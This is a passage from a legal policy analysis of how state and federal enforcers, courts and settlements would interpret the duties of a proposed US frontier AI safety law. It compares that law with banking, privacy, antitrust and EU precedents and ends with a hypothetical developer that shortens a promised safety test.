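Some of the variation among inspectors comes from how routine inspections work: one person spends an hour in a kitchen and writes down what they notice. Attorneys general don't do scheduled inspections. A lawsuit against an AI developer would take several lawyers months to prepare, experts would read the evidence, a supervisor would review the complaint, and a judge would eventually test it. That process should catch many of the slips and personal habits that make two inspectors differ.

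The differences that remained would matter more, though. A restaurant that gets an unusually strict inspector this spring will probably get a different one next time, and over thousands of visits the strict and lenient inspectors roughly balance. With only a handful of leading AI developers and few cases, the differences between enforcers would not average out. A single office with an unusual reading of the standard could set the terms of a case against a company whose model people use in every state.

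The causes that Agarwal and colleagues identified in banking don't depend on site visits, so they could also affect attorneys general, who have very different budgets and care about their own states' economies. In banking, these pressures made states more lenient than the federal agencies, which is the opposite of what companies fear from state enforcement of AI law.

State enforcers may not be as lenient with AI developers. The state examiners were supervising banks that lent to people in their own state. Among the companies that states sued in 2014 and whose location Cox and colleagues could identify, about two-thirds were also in-state. But few states are home to a leading AI developer, so most attorneys general would have no large local employer to protect. The banking study supports the general point that local interests affect how officials apply a federal rule, but whether those interests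 make enforcement stricter or more lenient depends on who bears the cost.

The inspection studies apply more directly to the independent verification organizations that would do the inspecting under the FRONTIER Act. These organizations would judge whether a model's safeguards were adequate, which is much closer to grading a bank than to filing a lawsuit. Two organizations could examine the same model and reach different conclusions, as bank examiners did even with a far more familiar subject and a common scale. The bill also has each very large developer hire its own organization, whereas banks in the study could not choose their examiners. Researchers could tell how lenient each examiner was only because the schedule sent both to the same bank. If each developer stays with one organization, no one will be able to make that comparison.

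The same problem applies to the auditors who check each year whether developers have followed their frameworks. Attorneys general would probably rely on the redacted audit reports when choosing whom to sue. Some differences between state cases could then start with the auditors, before any attorney general interprets the statute.

Open conflict may also not stay rare under an AI law, because states would be watching the same few companies. In consumer protection, with 1,000 companies, two states seldom investigate the same one, so their disagreements stay hidden. With five large developers, every state that opted in would watch all five and receive the same confidential incident reports. If one attorney general sued over an incident and the others didn't, the developer could point out that the rest had seen the same report. That wouldn't prove they thought the conduct legal, since some would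 lack the staff to sue and others might be happy to let another state pay for the case. But it would be much easier than it is now to see that enforcers had treated the same facts differently.

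## Do courts settle on one meaning?

Federal courts can give a statute one meaning for the whole country, but this takes years, and most disputes end before then. Meanwhile, companies look to settlements for guidance. Two recent Supreme Court decisions have also made it harder for a federal agency to decide what a statute means.

### From one judge to the whole country

A dispute usually starts before a trial judge, whose ruling binds only the two sides. The loser can appeal to one of twelve regional appeals courts, and every federal trial judge in that region, or circuit, must follow the appeals court's reading. If two appeals courts disagree, which is called a circuit split, the same words require different things in different states. The Supreme Court can end a split by choosing one reading for everybody, but it picks its own cases and can leave a split in place for years.

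New York's case against Citibank shows the early stages of a dispute over what a federal law means. In January 2024, the state accused the bank of failing to repay customers after scammers broke into their online accounts and wired the money away. A 1978 federal law, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits what customers lose in unauthorized electronic transfers, but it excludes certain transfers that banks make through wire networks. Citibank argued that the exclusion covers the whole transaction. New York argued that the exclusion covers only the payment between banks, so the law still protects customers when Citibank takes the money out of their accounts.

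Judge Oetken (2025), in *Opinion and Order*, sided with New York on a question that, as far as he knew, no court had decided. The exclusion describes a wire network as a service that "transfers funds". He reasoned that the phrase can only mean moving money between banks, because customers have no access to the network. He then presumed that "transfer" has the same narrow meaning earlier in the sentence.

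His ruling doesn't bind any other judge, but in *Federal District Court Finds Consumer Wire Transfers Are Subject to the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, the law firm Katten told banks to prepare for similar challenges. Federal courts have already split over the question, according to Mondaq's *Does Regulation E Apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers*. In a brief quoted by Payments Dive, six banking groups complained of steep costs from "precedent that now conflicts across jurisdictions". Perera (2026) reported in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* that the appeals judges who heard the case in April 2026 seemed receptive to Citibank. Banks that changed their practices after the first ruling may therefore have done so unnecessarily.

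The location of AI developers could reduce such conflicts over frontier AI. Several leading developers have their headquarters in California, and states sometimes sue a company in its home state, as they did with Meta. Federal courts can also send similar suits from around the country to one judge for the pretrial stage. The states' case against Meta was grouped this way, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that a judge who receives grouped cases applies the law of her own circuit to federal questions. If AI cases ended up in California in the same way, one appeals court's interpretation would apply to all of them.

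### Settlements that lawyers read like rulings

An appeals court can't interpret a law in a case that has settled, and states settle most of their large cases. Some settlements are consent judgments, and others are assurances, which are written promises to the attorney general that in some states need no judge's approval. Both bind only the company and the states that sign them.

Other companies study these settlements anyway. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, argued that the FTC's privacy settlements work much like common law, which judges build up case by case. After more than fifteen years of enforcement, there were hardly any court rulings because nearly every company had settled, so lawyers treated the settlements as precedent. Joel Winston, who left a senior post at the FTC for private practice, was surprised to find lawyers searching every word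 of the settlements for "hidden messages".

The FTC wanted this attention. Toby Levin, another former FTC lawyer, told Solove and Hartzog that the agency would watch to see whether an order had made an impression on the industry. If it hadn't, the FTC might bring more cases or send warning letters to companies with the same practice.

The system works only because the FTC is fairly consistent. It has no strict duty to follow its earlier settlements, but its staff cited them in internal memos when proposing new cases, and Solove and Hartzog found hardly any reports of contradictions. Chris Wolf, a privacy lawyer, told them that a consent order can influence companies nationwide at once, while courts can disagree with each other. Much of this evidence comes from people who worked for the FTC or advised its targets. They may overrate the settlements' coherence, but their accounts are good evidence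 of how lawyers use them.

Critics object that settlements lack what makes common law useful. Truth on the Market's *The FTC Still Has a Long Way to Go* (2020) argues that real common law develops from general principles that judges explain and later judges refine. *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law"* adds that the FTC's version of data security law probably differs from what courts would have produced. *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act* similarly complains that settlements in the agency's competition cases don't help the public tell lawful from unlawful conduct.

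Both sides can be right, because Solove and Hartzog describe what companies do, while the critics focus mostly on what the law means. A company that copies the terms of a settlement may avoid a lawsuit, but if someone sues it anyway, the judge can ignore all earlier settlements.

Hurwitz (2016), in *Data Security and the FTC's UnCommon Law*, suggested that the FTC could treat the lack of a data security policy as an unfair practice in itself. The FRONTIER Act would do something similar by requiring developers to publish a framework. An enforcer can check whether a document exists without deciding what good security is, but has to decide that to judge whether the document is adequate.

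State settlements work less well as precedent. Dishman (2021) points out in *Settling Data Protection Law* that a different group of states joins each one, so a company can't tell whether a new settlement replaces the terms of an older one or only reflects which states took part. A few leading offices negotiate for the rest, and groups of states generally keep no public archive. Attorneys general also often don't publish closing letters, which would explain why they decided not to sue.

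Dishman found state settlements more useful than the FTC's in one respect, because they usually name specific safeguards. Enforcers also copy from one another. States have used the FTC's standard terms as a framework, and the FTC's settlements with Facebook and Equifax included demands about board reporting and employee training that states had made earlier. A company could therefore learn something about what enforcers want from settlements it never signed, even though no court had approved their reading of the law.

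Small companies are even less likely than large ones to get a ruling. LabMD, a small laboratory company, fought the FTC over data security and won on appeal in 2018, but according to Dishman, the cost of the fight had already put it out of business.

### The end of deference to agencies

For forty years, a federal agency could often settle the meaning of a vague term itself. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 case, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. This kept the meaning consistent across circuits. If the Commerce Department had issued a binding and reasonable definition of "loss of control", judges in Texas and California would both have had to accept it.

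The U.S. Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now use independent judgment about what a federal statute means, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024). They can still give respect to an agency's view. The Court said such views could "inform" a judge's decision but not "supersede" it (quoted by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2024).

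A year later, the Court decided a case about unwanted faxes. The Hobbs Act, a federal law on how to challenge certain agencies' orders, sends those challenges straight to an appeals court. Some judges had concluded that the orders therefore bound trial courts in later lawsuits. The Court held 6–3 that a trial judge in an enforcement suit must interpret the statute independently, with appropriate respect for the agency, according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation* (2025). Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v McKesson Corp* (2025) adds that a judge who disagrees with the agency decides only the case at hand and leaves the order standing. Another judge could therefore still follow that order.

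Courts agree on one meaning much less often when they only respect an agency's reading than they did when they had to defer to it. Suppose three appeals courts consider a term with two plausible readings, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of agreeing with the agency. All three will adopt the same reading only 52 percent of the time. Under *Chevron*, all three would have accepted the agency's reading if it was reasonable.

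Deference had a drawback, though, because an agency under new leadership could replace one reasonable reading with another, and courts had to follow the new one. The CFPB's changes of position on "abusive" show that new leaders may often want to do this. A court's reading lasts until a higher court or Congress changes it. After *Loper Bright*, the meaning of a federal duty may vary more from region to region but less from one President to the next.

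### What an agency can still decide

Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term. Notice & Comment quotes *Loper Bright* as recognizing that some statutes "expressly delegate" this power, while others let an agency fill in the details of a program. The Cato Institute quotes a third kind, which lets an agency regulate within the limits of a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In these cases, a judge decides whether the agency stayed within its power, not whether it chose the best definition.

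COPPA, for example, lets the FTC add identifiers to its list of personal information. Tech Policy Press' *Protecting Kids Privacy Post-Chevron Deference* defends the FTC's rulemaking by arguing that Congress told the agency to write rules for changing technology.

Under the FRONTIER Act, judges everywhere would have to apply Commerce's valid regulations on the points that Congress told it to regulate, such as the minimum requirements for frameworks. "Loss of control" is not one of those points, so a judge could treat Commerce's view of the phrase as one argument among several. The duty to report incidents depends on a "reasonable belief", but "reasonable" describes what a developer knows and probably doesn't give Commerce any power to define "loss of control".

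### How judges have ruled in state cases since 2024

In *New York v. Citibank, N.A.*, the Bureau supported New York's reading of the exclusion for wire transfers but disagreed with the state about another section, which requires banks to list the recipients of transfers on account statements. New York thought naming a bank could be enough, while the Bureau said customers must see who ultimately received the money.

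Oetken cited *Loper Bright* and relied mainly on the statute's words, checking the phrase "on behalf of" in dictionaries from the 1960s. He didn't need to decide who was right about account statements. Because his reading didn't rest on the Bureau's authority, the Bureau could not have undone the ruling simply by changing its position later.

In the Meta case, Judge Gonzalez Rogers used the FTC's rule to decide what "directed to children" means, but took the meaning of "actual knowledge" from two Supreme Court cases, one about a retirement plan and the other about a patent on a deep fryer. In 2020, the judge in New Mexico's Tiny Lab case had relied much more on the FTC's commentary to interpret "actual knowledge". Two judges are too few to show a trend, but every judge can draw on the Supreme Court cases, so a familiar legal phrase can acquire a common meaning without an agency's help. Courts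 have no comparable history of interpreting "loss of control" of an AI model.

Michigan's case against Roku may encourage states to rely more on federal statutes. In 2026, a federal judge let the COPPA claims proceed but dismissed the state's other claims for lack of standing, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Michigan Federal Court Narrows Roku Privacy Suit to COPPA Claims*. A state that wanted to pursue both kinds of claim might have to file separate cases in two courts.

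### When states opposed the federal government over T-Mobile

Judges rarely have to choose between a state's view of a federal law and a federal agency's, because states and agencies usually sue on the same side. The merger of T-Mobile and Sprint was an exception. Federal antitrust law bans mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and both the Justice Department and the states can sue to stop one.

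T-Mobile and Sprint were the country's third- and fourth-largest mobile carriers. The Justice Department and several states initially sued to block their merger because it would leave only three national networks, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounts in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2020). They then agreed to the merger on conditions meant to help the satellite company Dish become a new competitor. Seven states joined that settlement, according to NAAG's *New York et al. v. Deutsche Telekom AG et al* (2020). Thirteen other states and the District of Columbia sued in New York because they thought the merger would still raise prices.

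States had therefore taken openly opposed positions on the same deal under the same federal law, which they have hardly ever done under the Dodd-Frank Act, HIPAA or COPPA. A merger presents every enforcer with the same facts at the same time, as a serious incident at an AI developer would. But the two groups mostly agreed on what the statute required and differed in their predictions about whether the conditions would preserve enough competition.

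The Justice Department and the Federal Communications Commission, which had both approved the merger, filed a *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) during the trial. They argued that the court should give weight to their approvals, according to Next TV's *Justice, FCC Defend T-Mobile-Sprint Merger in New York Court*.

Judge Victor Marrero ruled for T-Mobile and Sprint in February 2020. MLex's *T-Mobile-Sprint judge rules for companies* reports that he treated the federal agencies' conclusions as persuasive but not binding, and would not adopt them wholesale. He also held that federal approval did not protect the merger from the states' challenge. But he judged the merger with the federal conditions in place and declined to assume that the agencies would fail to enforce them.

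The federal government thus influenced the case both by giving its opinion and by changing the deal. *Loper Bright* still allows judges to respect an agency's opinion, and changing the deal never depended on deference. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that had agreed with Commerce on new safeguards could likewise ask the judge to take them into account before ordering anything further. That would help against an injunction, which concerns future conduct, but much less against penalties for past conduct.

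In *District Court Opinion in States Challenge to Sprint T-Mobile Marks New Low*, the American Antitrust Institute, which favors stricter merger enforcement, praised the states for acting after "failed federal enforcement." If the federal conditions were too weak, Marrero's approach made the states' job harder, because they had to show that a remedy they hadn't negotiated would fail. But an injunction from a single judge in New York would have stopped the merger nationwide, even though two federal agencies and seven other states had approved it.

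### How long a ruling takes

| State case | State sued | Trial judge's main ruling | Appeals court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania against Navient | October 2017 | 2018 | Ruled in 2020 |
| New York and others against T-Mobile | June 2019 | February 2020 | No appeal |
| New Mexico against Google, over schools | February 2020 | 2020 | Settled in 2021 before a ruling |
| States against Meta | 2023 | June 2026 | Settled in August 2026 |
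| New York against Citibank | January 2024 | January 2025 | Heard the case in April 2026 |

Pennsylvania got its appeals ruling in less than three years, but the court decided only whether the state's claims could go ahead, not what "abusive" means. The Citibank case took 26 months to reach a hearing in the appeals court, even with an early appeal. A company usually has to wait until a case ends to appeal, but Judge Oetken let Citibank appeal sooner and paused the case, according to Orrick's *District court grants bank's motion for stay pending appeal* (2025). The appeals court then took about five months to accept the appeal, as Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025) shows.

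A dispute over a duty's meaning therefore seems to take about three years to go from lawsuit to appeals ruling, if it gets that far, and the state may have investigated for a year or more before suing. A circuit split needs at least two such rulings, and the Supreme Court would usually need another year or so to resolve it. The faxes in the McLaughlin case dated from 2009 and 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in June 2025. It decided only how much weight courts should give the agency's reading, and sent the case back to the lower courts.

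AI developers replace their models much faster. When New York sued Citibank in January 2024, OpenAI's best public model was a version of GPT-4. By the hearing in April 2026, OpenAI had released o1, o3, GPT-5 and several updates to GPT-5. By the time an appeals court ruled on how a developer had tested a model, the developer would probably have replaced it.

Some rulings would stay useful longer than others. A ruling on when the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident begins would apply just as well to the next model, but a ruling on which safety tests were "widely-accepted" in 2027 might be little help in 2030.

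The delay also makes appeals rulings less likely. With penalties of up to $1 million a day, a developer that kept to its own reading for three years could owe almost $1.1 billion if it lost. Most would presumably comply or settle long before then, so the appeals court would never hear the case. The US Attorney General's right to join a state's case and appeal could help, because the federal government would face no daily penalty while it waited for a ruling.

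Trial judges can move faster when they have to. Marrero ruled about eight months after the states sued T-Mobile, because the companies were waiting to merge. A state that asked a judge to block a model's release might get a ruling even sooner. But it would be one judge's ruling, and the developer might change the model rather than spend years on an appeal.

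## Can enforcers agree on one meaning among themselves?

Enforcers can agree on what a law means without waiting for a court to decide. State attorneys general often settle on a shared reading while working on a case together, and in the 1980s they published guidelines that openly contradicted the Justice Department's. But no one can force a state to accept what the others have agreed, whereas European privacy authorities can bind a dissenting member by vote.

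### How a multistate action works

A multistate action usually starts with one attorney general, or a few, who investigate a company and then offer to lead a group. Dishman (2020), in *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions*, compares the group to a pyramid. The leading offices organize document review, file the first lawsuits and negotiate with the company, often through an executive committee. Below them, other offices lend staff, share costs and discuss strategy on regular conference calls, while some states contribute only a signature.

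The same offices tend to lead. New York has led about twice as often as the next most active state. The rest of the top ten are California, Massachusetts, Texas, Florida, Illinois, Ohio, Connecticut, Oregon and Washington. When a group adopts a reading of a law, that reading probably started in one of these offices.

When a deal is close, the leaders send the terms to other states, including some that had no part in the case, and ask whether they want to sign. A state that joins this late presumably has little chance to change the terms.

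When attorneys general jointly enforce state law, each files a nearly identical complaint in their own state's courts, but under a federal statute they can all sign one complaint in one federal court. A group suing under the FRONTIER Act could do this, which would commit every signer to the same reading of the Act, at least for that case.

Only states that sign a settlement get a share of the money, and a state that leads the case can get a larger share than one that joins. Connecticut, which led the Anthem case, received about four times the average share, though shares can also depend on how many residents a breach affected.

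### Why states join or stay out

Joining a settlement is an easy choice for a small office, because the office gets money for its residents at almost no cost and refusing wouldn't stop the settlement. Companies also want as many states as possible to sign, because any state left out could sue later.

The 2012 National Mortgage Settlement shows why some states hold out anyway. Forty-nine states and the federal government settled with the five largest mortgage servicers for $25 billion over improper foreclosures. California left the talks in September 2011 because its attorney general, Kamala Harris, thought the offer was too small, and returned after winning more for its homeowners. Oklahoma never joined. Its attorney general, Scott Pruitt, objected that the deal had shifted from addressing specific misconduct to regulating the industry, and he negotiated a separate settlement.

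California was arguing about the price. Only Oklahoma's objection, which was about what enforcers could properly demand, resembles a disagreement over the law, and it had little effect on the final deal. A state usually has to be large to improve the terms by walking out.

Signing a settlement also doesn't mean that a state had a good case. Dishman points out that states with weak claims can join a settlement with states that have strong ones, since no court tests either claim.

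### When one enforcer follows another

Enforcers can also come to agree without forming a group, as one after another pursues a company for the same conduct. Deutsche Bank had helped manipulate LIBOR, an interest rate used in financial contracts around the world. In 2015, it paid federal, New York and British authorities more than $2.5 billion. It paid $220 million in 2017 to settle with forty-five attorneys general and another $240 million in 2018 to settle a private class action.

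Dishman calls it "piggybacking" when an enforcer joins or copies a case after someone else has paid for the investigation. It becomes "piling on" when the combined penalties are out of proportion to the misconduct. Several cases may be necessary to compensate everyone and deter other companies. But Dishman worries that multistate actions make excessive punishment more likely, because a few offices can copy a federal case and then bring in dozens of others.

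Piggybacking can also lead to too little enforcement. If other states can share the recovery without sharing the work, an office has less reason to start an expensive investigation. Enforcers who all join one famous case may neglect local fraud. And a company that expects more suits to follow may refuse to settle the first one, which makes that case slower and costlier.

Enforcers mostly face pressure to enforce more, which Dishman calls a "ratchet up" effect. This pressure makes it easier for them to keep agreeing on a strict reading than on a lenient one, because a single state can break a lenient agreement by enforcing more strictly.

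Some scholars would divide the work instead. Dishman discusses a proposal under which certain federal agencies would enforce specific rules, while attorneys general and private plaintiffs would enforce broad principles. For AI safety, this would give the vaguest duties to the enforcers with no common superior. Dishman doubts that anyone could separate the two kinds of case in practice and thinks partnerships between enforcers are more promising.

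### Are coalitions splitting by party?

If attorneys general increasingly work with members of their own party, a federal law could end up with two readings. Lemos and Young found attorneys general "fairly polarized" in 2018 and thought Democrats and Republicans were increasingly pursuing different causes or taking opposite sides in the same case. In the 2012 Supreme Court case over the Affordable Care Act, for example, twenty-six states opposed the law and eleven supported it. Iowa was on both sides because its governor and attorney general disagreed.

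That case was about whether a federal policy was lawful, not whether a company had broken a federal rule. Lemos and Young distinguish vertical conflicts, in which states want to make their own choices, from horizontal ones, in which groups of states compete to set policy for everyone. They expect horizontal conflicts to worsen polarization. State suits under an AI safety law would often create horizontal conflicts, since a developer that changed a model to satisfy New York would usually change it for Texas too.

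In cases against companies, though, attorneys general still often cooperate across party lines, as they did against Meta and OneMain. Partisan division and cooperation both appeared in 2025, when the Trump administration was cutting back the CFPB. According to *22 State AGs Sue CFPB Acting Director for Loss of Access* (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026), only Democratic attorneys general opposed plans to reduce the agency's oversight, warned a court against dismantling it, and sued its acting director. But attorneys general from both parties urged the agency to pay refunds it owed consumers.

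The evidence from antitrust is mixed. In 2001, the Justice Department settled its monopoly case against Microsoft. Nine of the states that had sued alongside it accepted the settlement, while nine others and the District of Columbia kept litigating for stronger terms. Both groups included Democrats and Republicans. New York's Democratic attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, accepted the deal, and Republicans in Utah and Kansas rejected it.

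The T-Mobile merger in 2019 divided the states much more clearly by party. All thirteen states that went to trial against the merger had Democratic attorneys general, while the first five to join the Justice Department's settlement had Republican ones. Texas, which had a Republican attorney general, joined the challengers but settled with the company before trial. Two cases can't establish a trend, but the change between them is what Lemos and Young's account would predict.

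AI safety might not follow the same pattern. The forty attorneys general who opposed blocking state AI laws came from both parties, but it is easier to agree that states should have power than to agree on how to use it. If two blocs did form, the lenient one could support a developer in court, which might make it harder for the strict one to win. Lemos and Young warn that judges and politicians may turn against state suits that look bitterly partisan.

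### When the states wrote their own antitrust guidelines

The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) has tried to get states to agree before they sue. Its best-known attempt was in the 1980s, when the states thought the Reagan administration was enforcing antitrust law too weakly.

In January 1985, the Justice Department published guidelines on vertical restraints, the limits a manufacturer places on the shops that sell its goods. The department considered most of them harmless or useful. NAAG was far more suspicious of these restraints in the guidelines it published that December, and insisted that a manufacturer always breaks the law when it makes shops agree to charge a minimum price. The states had good support for this, because the Supreme Court had held such agreements illegal in 1911 and had not overruled that decision. Congress sided with the states the same month, declaring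 that the department's guidelines did not accurately state the law.

NAAG's guidelines on mergers followed in 1987. The states and the department were interpreting the same federal ban on anticompetitive mergers but disagreed about its purpose. The department cared mainly about economic efficiency and was willing to consider whether a merger would cut costs. The states thought Congress had mainly wanted to stop companies from gaining the power to overcharge consumers, so they gave much less weight to cost savings.

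NAAG's method also tended to define markets more narrowly, which could decide a case. The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of companies' market shares, so a merger raises it by twice the product of the merging companies' shares. Suppose two cola makers each have 4 percent of the soft drink market but 20 percent of the cola market. If the market is soft drinks, their merger raises the measure by 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 points, which the department would have ignored. If the market is colas, the increase is 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 points, which would have concerned almost any enforcer.

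The guidelines had no legal force, and each attorney general could ignore them. But they gave companies a rare public statement of how the states as a group read a federal law. Because the states mostly agreed with one another and disagreed with the federal agency, a company planning a merger had to consider two readings instead of fifty.

Most of the conflict faded within a decade. The department and the FTC issued new merger guidelines in 1992, and NAAG revised its own in 1993 to bring them closer to the federal method. That year, under President Clinton, the department withdrew its guidelines on vertical restraints. Federal and state enforcers later agreed on a protocol for investigating mergers together.

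Neither side had persuaded the other about minimum prices, however, and the Supreme Court ended that dispute in 2007. It overruled its 1911 decision, which thirty-seven states had asked it to keep, and held that courts must weigh the harms and benefits of each agreement. The states had shared their reading for more than twenty years, but their consensus couldn't preserve it once the Court disagreed.

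### Posner's objection and a reply

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and leading antitrust scholar, thought the states should mostly stay out of antitrust enforcement. He had tried to mediate a settlement of the Microsoft case in 1999 and 2000, but the talks failed. In a 2004 article, he described state attorneys general as short of money and likely to "take a free ride" on the Justice Department's work (quoted in Dishman). He also thought they were too open to pressure from local businesses seeking protection from competitors. He would have let states sue mainly when a price-fixing company had overcharged the state itself.

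Stephen Calkins, a former general counsel of the FTC, had made the case for the states a year earlier. He argued that they know local markets, work closely with local institutions and are good at getting money to the people a company has harmed.

A supermarket merger in California supports Calkins. In 1988, the FTC let American Stores buy a rival chain, Lucky Stores, on the condition that it sell some shops. California's attorney general thought the combined company would still raise prices for local shoppers and sued under the same federal law. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 1990 that a court could order the company to break up the merger, even though the FTC had approved it. California wasn't free riding, because the FTC had no lawsuit to join.

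Posner's point about free riding is strongest when states repeat a federal case, but such cases also do the least to create conflicting interpretations of the law.

Calkins's reply works less well for AI safety. California's lawyers could find out which supermarkets competed in Fresno, but local knowledge won't help them judge whether a model could assist in making a biological weapon.

### What can a federal agency do about a state's lawsuit?

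Congress usually gives the federal government some control over state cases. The table compares three statutes in the U.S. Code with the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives.

| | Dodd-Frank, section 1042 | HIPAA | COPPA | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State must send notice and its complaint | To the CFPB and any federal banking supervisor | To HHS | To the FTC | To the US Attorney General and, under section 4, Commerce |
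| Federal official can intervene and appeal | Yes, and can move the case to federal court | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only the US Attorney General |
| Pending federal case bars new state suits | No | Yes, over the same violation | Yes, against the same defendant over the same regulation | Yes, against the same defendant over the same violations |
| Pending federal case pauses existing state suits | No | No | No | Yes, on the same violations |

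All four require the state to give notice before it files, unless that isn't practical. The Dodd-Frank Act requires only "timely" notice, and the CFPB's rules set the period at 10 days, according to Mayer Brown (2025). When the CFPB proposed dropping those rules in 2025, industry groups objected that the rules promote consistent enforcement, and the CFPB kept them.

COPPA's bar on new suits may be the broadest. It covers violations of "that regulation", according to the text on govinfo, and the FTC put nearly all of its COPPA requirements in one rule. If the FTC sued an app maker for failing to get parents' consent, the company could argue that no state may sue it even for a different violation, such as keeping children's data too long.

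The FRONTIER Act gives the federal government the most control because it alone lets a federal case pause a state case already under way. Rep. Trahan's office named COPPA as a model for shared enforcement, but COPPA has no such pause. The federal government can use this power only by bringing its own case, so an administration that thinks a developer did nothing wrong would have to accuse it of breaking the law to pause a state's case.

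None of the four lets a federal official impose an interpretation on a state or provides a way to settle disagreements between states.

There seems to be no published count of how often federal officials have intervened. In the better-known episodes under the Dodd-Frank Act, the CFPB helped states, then stepped back, but did not restrain them. In Pennsylvania's case against Navient, the agency told the appeals court that nothing in section 1042 prevents a parallel state case (CFPB, *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Navient Corp*). The law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel's *CFPB Supports Broad Assertion of State Enforcement Power* concluded that the agency's 2022 rule largely set aside its right to intervene.

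The CFPB's new leadership withdrew some of this help in 2025. The agency left a lawsuit it had brought with New York against the car lender Credit Acceptance (Protect Borrowers' *CFPB Pending Enforcement Actions Memo*, 2025). It also asked to withdraw its brief supporting New York against Citibank, arguing that an agency can't amend its regulations through court filings (America's Credit Unions' *The Big Fifty*). New York could still continue both cases with less support.

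Federal agencies can also influence states more gently, through money, shared information and joint procedures, as Strasser, McHugh and colleagues (2023) describe in *Should Conscription of State Attorneys General Be a Recognized Fourth Form*. In 2022, the Agriculture Department offered attorneys general up to $15 million to enforce competition law in farming. More than forty states have agreed to share information with the Federal Communications Commission about illegal automated calls. The joint merger protocol covers matters such as confidential documents, witnesses and settlement talks.

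These arrangements can help officials agree early, while they are still deciding what the evidence shows. Commerce and the states could do something similar with AI incident reports, for example by discussing each month which events counted as a loss of control. But this cooperation lasts only as long as both sides want it. Strasser and colleagues also warn that if an agency leaves most of the work to states and joins their cases late, companies may face "inconsistent standards".

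### How Europe breaks a tie

National authorities across Europe enforce one privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Like American states, they can disagree about what a shared law requires, but they have a procedure the states lack for settling the disagreement by binding vote.

When a company operates in several countries, the authority where it has its main European base takes the lead. For Meta, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority won't accept an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the heads of the national authorities.

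The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months if the case is complex. If it can't, it has another two weeks to decide by a simple majority, with the chair breaking any tie. The lead authority must then issue a final decision that follows the Board's.

A case about Facebook shows how much the vote can change. On the day the GDPR took effect, a privacy group complained that Meta was using people's data for personalized advertising without valid consent. Meta argued that it didn't need consent because the advertising was necessary to perform its contract with users. In its 2021 draft, the Irish authority accepted that Meta could rely on this argument, found only that Meta had explained itself poorly to users, and proposed a fine of €28 million to €36 million.

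Ten other authorities objected to the Irish reading, and in December 2022 the Board rejected it. The final decision, announced in January 2023, held that Meta could not use the contract to justify the advertising. It also raised the fine to €210 million, almost six times the top of the proposed range. The Board had changed both the severity of enforcement and the meaning of the rule, which no group of American attorneys general could do in another state's case.

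The procedure has been slow. More than four and a half years passed between the complaint and the final decision, longer than an American dispute usually takes to reach an appeals ruling. Even after the vote, Ireland sued to cancel the Board's order that it investigate Meta further. An EU court ruled against Ireland in January 2025.

The EU adopted a reform in late 2025 to speed up cases. From April 2027, a lead authority will generally have 15 months to investigate and prepare a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. It will also have to send the other authorities an early summary of the main issues, so they can raise disagreements before it settles on an interpretation. Simple cases will follow a shorter procedure. Disputes that the authorities can't resolve this way will still go to the binding vote.

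### One office for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the Commission's AI Office carries out that enforcement. National authorities supervise many other uses of AI under the Act. They can ask the Commission to act against model providers but can't bring their own cases over those duties.

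The EU AI Act's duties are no more precise than the FRONTIER Act's. Providers of the most capable models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

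A developer therefore needs to learn only one enforcer's view of what adequate mitigation means, though the EU's courts can overrule it. But Europe has no second enforcer to step in if the AI Office accepts a weak safety plan. The French and German authorities can complain to the Commission, but neither can bring its own case, as California did after the FTC approved the supermarket merger.

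## How would state enforcement change what AI safety duties require?

In Europe, one office decides what developers of the most capable models must do. Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Attorney General and every state attorney general who opted in could each take their own position on what developers must do. If they disagreed about a single safety test, what other developers could learn from the dispute would depend heavily on how it ended.

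### A test cut from six weeks to two

Suppose a developer called Halyard has published a framework promising that, before it releases any model, outside experts will spend six weeks trying to get the model to break into secure computer systems. A competitor is about to launch, so Halyard ends the test after two weeks and releases its model. Its public report gives the true length of the test. Sixty days later, Halyard posts a note explaining that new automated tools let the experts work faster. After complaints, it has the experts complete the other four weeks. They finish 100 days after the release and find nothing serious.

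Oregon, Ohio and Georgia have all opted in, and they agree on these facts.

| State | Its reading | Length of the violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Halyard failed to "comply with" its framework | 100 days, from the release until the experts finished | $100 million |
| Ohio | Halyard made a material modification and justified it late | 30 days, from the deadline until the note | $30 million |
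| Georgia | Halyard broke no duty | None | None |

Halyard could tell Oregon that it broke its promise only once, on the day of the release, which would reduce the maximum penalty to $1 million. It could tell Ohio that it never edited its framework. But the bill's definition of a material modification includes a significant change in how a developer assesses catastrophic risk under its framework, so cutting a test may count as one. Georgia accepts that the new tools covered the same ground in two weeks. It also points out that the annual auditor checks only whether a developer has "substantially complied".

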